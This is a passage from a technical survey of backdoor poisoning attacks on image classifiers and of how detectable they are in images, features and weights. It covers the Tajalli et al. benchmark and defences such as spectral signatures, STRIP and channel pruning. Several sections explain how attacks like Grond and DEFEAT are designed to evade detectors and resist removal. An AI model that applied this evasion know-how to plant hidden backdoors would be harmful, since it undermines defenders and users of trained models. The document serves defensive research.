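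In the test by Wahida and colleagues, the vote flagged 45 images, of which 37 were poisoned. That share was high because more than a tenth of the test images were poisoned. If only 0.3% were poisoned and the error rates stayed the same, only about one in 11 flagged images would be poisoned. The frequency detector flagged 12.1% of clean images on GTSRB, so at the same 0.3% rate, only about one in 41 of the images it flagged would be poisoned, even if it found every poisoned image.

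A second detector would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two detectors with the error rates in the example would both flag 90% of the poisoned images but only 0.25% of the clean ones, so about half of the images flagged by both would be poisoned. In practice, the gain is smaller because fine texture can cause errors in several of these methods at once.

A curator can also delete every flagged image without checking it. In the example, this removes 5% of the clean images and leaves 15 poisoned ones in the dataset. That would stop many attacks, but Yang and colleagues' checkerboard trigger worked on CIFAR-10 with a single poisoned image. The deletions would also be uneven, since a detector that flags texture as a trigger would remove more pictures of furry animals than of aeroplanes against a clear sky.

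## Does a small visual change mean a well-hidden backdoor?

A curator who has only the images may never find a faint trigger. But a backdoor also changes the trained model, and anyone who has the model can examine its internal features and weights. Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks on four datasets, measuring the differences each backdoor left in the images, features and weights. They found that a small difference in the images is a poor guide to the size of the differences in the features and weights.

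### Measuring a footprint in the features

One of their feature measures is the silhouette score, which indicates how clearly the model separates poisoned images from clean ones. They run both kinds of training image through the backdoored model and record the output of the layer before the last, which in ResNet18 is 512 numbers per image. A method called t-SNE then places the images on a plane so that images with similar features tend to end up close together. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own group (clean or poisoned) and b its average distance to the images in the other group. The image's score is

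s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the silhouette score is the average over all images. If a poisoned image is 2 units from the other poisoned images on average and 8 units from the clean ones, s is 0.75. If both distances are 5, s is 0. A silhouette score near 1 means two tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

The silhouette score can mislead when poisoned images form several clumps. WaNet's poisoned images group by their original class, which increases the average distance between them and lowers the score. Tajalli and colleagues therefore added CDBI, which compares the clean images of the target class with the poisoned images from one original class at a time. It divides the combined spread of the two groups by the distance between their centres, then averages the results across the original classes, so a higher value means more overlap. On CIFAR-10, WaNet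 looks better hidden than Blend by silhouette score (0.382 against 0.473) but worse hidden by CDBI (0.641 against 0.738).

### Measuring a footprint in the weights

Each layer of a convolutional network has many channels, which respond to different patterns in the layer's input. A backdoor may rely on a few channels that respond very strongly to the trigger. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, look for these channels by calculating an upper bound on how much each channel's output can change for a given change in the image. They call this the upper bound on the channel Lipschitz constant (UCLC).

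Suppose a channel computes 3a + 4b from two inputs. If the inputs change by an ℓ2 distance of 1, the output changes by at most √(3² + 4²) = 5, which happens when a rises by 0.6 and b by 0.8. If the earlier layers can at most double a change in the image, the bound for this channel is 10. In general, for channel k in layer l,

UCLC = σ(w_k) · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_{l−1}),

where w_k holds the channel's weights, W₁ to W_{l−1} hold those of the earlier layers, and σ is the largest factor by which a set of weights can stretch a change. Within one layer, the earlier factors are the same for every channel, so Zheng and colleagues compare only σ(w_k). On CIFAR-10, they removed every channel more than three standard deviations above its layer's average. This lowered the ASR from 99.7% to 0.6% for WaNet and from 100% to 1.4% for BadNets, and cost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on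 clean images. The method needs neither images nor the trigger.

The bound can be much too high, because the channel may not respond to the change that the earlier layers amplify most. *BAN* (2024) also points out that the link between a channel's bound and the whole network's bound remains largely unexamined.

Zheng and colleagues define a second measure, trigger-activated change (TAC), which requires the trigger. TAC is the average change in a channel's output when the attacker adds the trigger to an image.

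### The benchmark's results

The table shows selected results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate is 5%, except for Adap-Patch (0.3%) and DFBA, which edits the weights directly and poisons no images. UCLC is the highest value in any layer, and TAC is the highest value in the last convolutional layer. A model without a backdoor has a UCLC of 6.09.

| Attack | ASR | PSNR | Silhouette score | UCLC | TAC |
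|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 40.5 dB | 0.500 | 9.42 | 8.5 |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 31.5 dB | 0.382 | 6.33 | 10.7 |
| Grond | 92.9% | 30.7 dB | 0.435 | 3.60 | 2.4 |
| BadNets | 100% | 25.8 dB | 0.507 | 6.59 | 3.9 |
| DFBA | 100% | 25.3 dB | – | 17.8 | 413 |
| Blend | 99.8% | 21.0 dB | 0.473 | 6.49 | 3.1 |
| Narcissus | 100% | 24.2 dB in training, 14.9 dB at test | 0.491 | 7.37 | 6.2 |
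| Adap-Patch | 92.2% | 28.7 dB in training, 18.2 dB at test | 0.050 | 9.91 | 3.9 |

BppAttack changes the images least, but the model separates its poisoned images from clean ones about as clearly as it does those of BadNets. The backdoored model's UCLC is also 55% higher than a clean model's. WaNet and BppAttack have more than twice the TAC of BadNets and Blend, although their triggers are much fainter. However, that difference depends on the poisoning rate. BadNets has a TAC of 8.0 when only 0.3% of the images are poisoned.

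*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces Adap-Patch, which gives some triggered training images their correct labels and varies the trigger. This weakens the link between the trigger and the target label, so the poisoned images overlap with clean ones in the model's features, even though the patches are easy to measure in the pixels. BadNets has a silhouette score of 0.355 at the same poisoning rate.

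*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) presents Grond, a clean-label attack designed to leave little trace in the weights. After each pass through the training data, Grond finds channels with an unusually high UCLC and resets their weights to the layer's average. The resulting UCLC is 41% below that of a clean model. Tajalli and colleagues treat a lower UCLC as a smaller footprint, but a defender who knew the normal range might find such a low value suspicious too.

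The number of poisoned images can matter more than how they look. When Narcissus poisoned 150 images instead of 2,500, its silhouette score fell from 0.491 to −0.007, but its ASR was still 98.9%. The PSNR of each poisoned image was the same in both cases.

Tajalli and colleagues compared the measures across 76 backdoored ResNet18 models, one for each combination of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. They ranked the models by each measure, from smallest to largest footprint, and calculated how well the rankings agreed.

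| Measures compared | Average rank correlation within datasets | All datasets pooled (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Images with images | +0.69 | +0.66 (0.43 to 0.80) |
| Features with features | +0.61 | +0.57 (0.42 to 0.65) |
| Weights with weights | +0.50 | +0.27 (−0.04 to 0.52) |
| Images with features | −0.09 | −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Images with weights | −0.28 | −0.24 (−0.41 to 0.07) |
| Features with weights | +0.42 | +0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) |

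Image measures mostly correlate with each other, hardly correlate with feature measures, and correlate somewhat inversely with weight measures. The intervals are wide because the 76 models come from only ten attacks, and models with the same attack tend to have similar footprints. The inverse correlation could therefore be due to chance. It could also partly result from how TUP, one of the weight measures, is calculated. TUP multiplies a channel's UCLC by the ratio of its TAC in the backdoored model to its TAC in a clean one. A large trigger also changes a clean model's features, which lowers the ratio, so conspicuous attacks may get a low TUP for that reason alone.

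The evidence is stronger that image measures are a poor guide to the other kinds of measure. On average, correlations between measures of the same kind were 0.50 higher than those between different kinds (interval 0.28 to 0.62). The difference was still 0.35 after Tajalli and colleagues left out derived measures, including TUP.

BppAttack had the smallest footprint in the images, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. Averaged over its models, BppAttack was at the 15th percentile for images but at the 67th for features and the 70th for weights. Grond was the most balanced, at the 42nd percentile for images, the 33rd for features and the 19th for weights.

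These comparisons do not show that making a trigger fainter leaves larger traces in the model's features and weights. WaNet and BadNets differ in trigger type and in the attacker's control over training, as well as in visibility. A direct test would tighten the visual constraint on one attack in steps and measure the features and weights at each step.

### Why a failed attack looks well hidden

A model that has not learned a trigger processes a truck image with the trigger like any other truck image. The model's features hardly change and no channel responds strongly, so the attack appears to have almost no detectable effect on the model.

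This happened when Tajalli and colleagues used WaNet and BppAttack on a vision transformer. The next table includes DSWD, which measures how far the trigger shifts the features of test images, with 0 meaning no shift.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 ASR | ResNet18 DSWD | Transformer ASR | Transformer DSWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 2.01 | 100% | 2.72 |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 1.83 | 22.1% | 0.29 |
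| BppAttack | 99.8% | 1.91 | 3.5% | 0.02 |

BppAttack failed on the transformer, though it would seem almost perfectly hidden there if judged by DSWD alone. The same can happen within one type of network. On Imagenette, cutting BppAttack's poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3% lowered its TAC from 59.2 to 0.4, but also lowered its ASR from 73.6% to 1.0%.

Failed attacks do not explain the benchmark's main result. When Tajalli and colleagues dropped the 15 models with an ASR below 60%, the pooled correlation between image and weight measures went from −0.24 to −0.32, further from agreement. The same three attacks still had the smallest footprints. A stricter cut-off of 80% left only one model each for Adap-Patch and Grond, so they retrained each of those models 14 times. Adap-Patch's silhouette score never exceeded 0.20, while the lowest among 28 models with BadNets, Blend, WaNet or BppAttack was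 0.37. Grond's UCLC never exceeded 4.60, while the lowest for the others was 6.04.

Attacks with small footprints inside the model often had a lower attack success rate (ASR). The model with the smallest feature footprint, attacked with Adap-Patch on TinyImageNet, had an ASR of only 41.6%. There was almost no such trade-off for footprints in the images, where BppAttack and DFBA had the smallest footprints and an ASR close to 100%.

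### How detectors use these footprints

**Activation clustering** checks whether images with the same label form two distinct groups. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues train a model on the suspect data, take the features of all images with one label and divide them into two clusters. A real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker may get the same label for different reasons, so their features differ. In tests on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, more than 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones. The algorithm produces two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender has to check whether one is unusually small or the silhouette score is high. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for this score. WaNet and BppAttack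 are well above this in the CIFAR-10 table, although the benchmark computes the score somewhat differently.

**Spectral signatures** help detect poisoned images by using the direction in which the features of one class vary most. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, subtract the class average from each image's features, measure how far the result extends in that direction, and remove the images with the highest scores. Some of their triggers were a single pixel that could pass for dirt or part of a cloud. The method failed on raw pixels because ordinary variation between photographs hid the trigger. It worked on the features because training had amplified the trigger, which predicted the label well. When they added poisoned cars to the cat class, the largest singular value, which measures variation in the main direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. *SCRUB-FL*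 (2026) describes a defence that still uses this kind of score.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the averages of the clean and poisoned features are far enough apart:

distance² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

where σ² limits the variance in any direction and ε is the poisoned share of the class. At a share of 10%, the averages must be 7.7σ apart, and at 1% they must be 24.5σ apart. The method may still work below this distance, but the formula helps explain why a few poisoned images are harder to find.

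Clean-label attacks can avoid the separation. Saha and colleagues tested the spectral signatures defence against their hidden-trigger attack, with 100 poisoned images among 900 in the target class. The defence flagged 135 images for each pair of classes. For most pairs, none of the flagged images was poisoned, although a random choice would have caught about 15. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* also reports poor separation for a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. So a faint trigger does not always leave an obvious trace in the features.

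**STRIP** (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests images while the model is in use. It blends each incoming image with many others and checks the model's predictions, which vary for a clean image but tend to stay at the target label for a triggered one. At a setting that wrongly rejected 1% of clean images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall. It works for large and small triggers, as long as the trigger works on any image and survives blending. A very faint trigger may not survive, in which case a visual constraint would help the attacker evade STRIP.

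**Trigger reconstruction** needs the model and some clean images. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every image. A label that needs an unusually small patch is probably a backdoor's target. The search's success depends more on the trigger's form than on its visibility. It works well against fixed patterns such as BadNets, but it can't find WaNet's warp, which is not a patch. Later methods therefore search for a change in the features instead of the pixels.

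Tajalli and colleagues tested ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Each defence's results were most closely related to the kind of footprint it uses, and no single measure predicted the results of all ten.

Other defences try to remove the backdoor by pruning suspicious channels or fine-tuning the model. Xu, Koffas and colleagues applied four pruning and five fine-tuning methods to ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the average ASR afterwards.

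| Attack | No defence | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| Blend | 100% | 39.7% | 62.0% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| BppAttack | 99.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% |

The two attacks with faint triggers were much easier to remove than the two with visible ones. Xu, Koffas and colleagues suggest that a model needs more prominent internal features to respond to a smaller change in the pixels. Grond's trigger is also faint, changing pixels by at most 8/255, so a faint trigger does not have to produce prominent features. The pattern also did not hold on a larger dataset. On 200 ImageNet classes, with a different network and three defences, the average remaining ASR was 49.2% for WaNet, 31.0% for BadNets and 18.2% for Blend.

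### Attacks that also constrain the features

Some attackers add a second similarity term so that triggered images resemble clean ones inside the model. Zhong and colleagues, whose trigger changes pixel values by at most one level, add

α · ‖ f(T(x)) − f̄_t ‖²

to the training loss. Here f(T(x)) stands for the features of the triggered image and f̄_t for the average features of clean images from the target class. To test the term, they pruned the channels that respond least to clean images. Without the term, removing 504 of these channels lowered the ASR on CelebA to 23%, while accuracy on clean images fell by only about three points. With it, they could not prune away the backdoor without also damaging clean accuracy. This is good evidence that the term made the attack harder to remove by pruning.

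Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DEFEAT*, use a different comparison. They attach a small classifier to each of several layers and penalise

Σ_l λ_l · | h_l(x) − h_l(T(x)) |,

where h_l gives the class scores that the classifier computes from layer l and λ_l is the layer's weight. The triggered image should thus look like its own original in these layers, even though the model's final answer must change. The trigger is a single noise pattern, with a penalty if its ℓ2 norm exceeds a set budget.

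DEFEAT had an ASR of at least 98.7% on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ten ImageNet classes. Neural Cleanse did not flag its models, and STRIP could hardly distinguish its triggered images from clean ones on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. After 20 rounds of a defence that retrains the model guided by a second network, DEFEAT's ASR on ImageNet was still 80.0%, compared with 7.5–36.0% for five other attacks.

Zhao and colleagues did not test the same attack without the feature term, so it is unclear how much of this resistance comes from that term. They also did not test activation clustering or spectral signatures, which look for differences between images with the same label. A poisoned image of a truck labelled "bird" might still stand out if its features resemble those of a truck. Zhong and colleagues' term addresses this more directly by pulling the features towards the target class, but they did not run those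 two tests either. In both papers the attacker controls training, so a customer who receives only the model would not have the poisoned images needed to run them.

The image scores are also hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues report a PSNR of 21.3 dB for DEFEAT on CIFAR-10, but strictly enforcing its budget would guarantee at least 34.9 dB. They measured 19.3 dB for WaNet, while Tajalli and colleagues measured 31.5 dB on the same dataset.

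### Limits of the benchmark and advice for reporting

The benchmark does not rank the attacks, because some attackers control much more than others. Two of the benchmark's four authors, Xu and Picek, also helped design Grond, the attack that leaves the smallest trace in the model's weights.

Several of the measures are unstable. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks with different random starting points, UCLC and TAC typically varied by about 17%, and UCLC's rankings of the attacks were almost unrelated from one run to another. The small gap between BadNets (6.59) and a clean model (6.09) therefore means little. CDBI depends on the t-SNE layout, and on CIFAR-10 its ranking of attacks agreed only moderately (0.52) with the one from the original 512 features. UCLC and TAC apply only to convolutional networks, so the benchmark has no weight results for the transformer.

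Most of the measures also require information that a defender lacks, such as the trigger or a list of the poisoned images. Only UCLC can be computed from the model's weights alone. So a large footprint shows that a difference exists, but a defender may have no practical way to find it.

Tajalli and colleagues advise researchers to report attack success alongside every footprint, as well as the poisoning rate and what the attacker controls. Researchers who call an attack stealthy should specify whether they mean the images, the features, the weights or resistance to a particular defence. If they make a broad claim, they should include at least one measure each for the images, features and weights. For images, Tajalli and colleagues recommend reporting both a pixel score and a perceptual one, and stating clearly whether the scores describe the poisoned training images or the triggered test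 images. They advise against combining the measures into a single stealth score, because attackers could design their triggers to score well on it.
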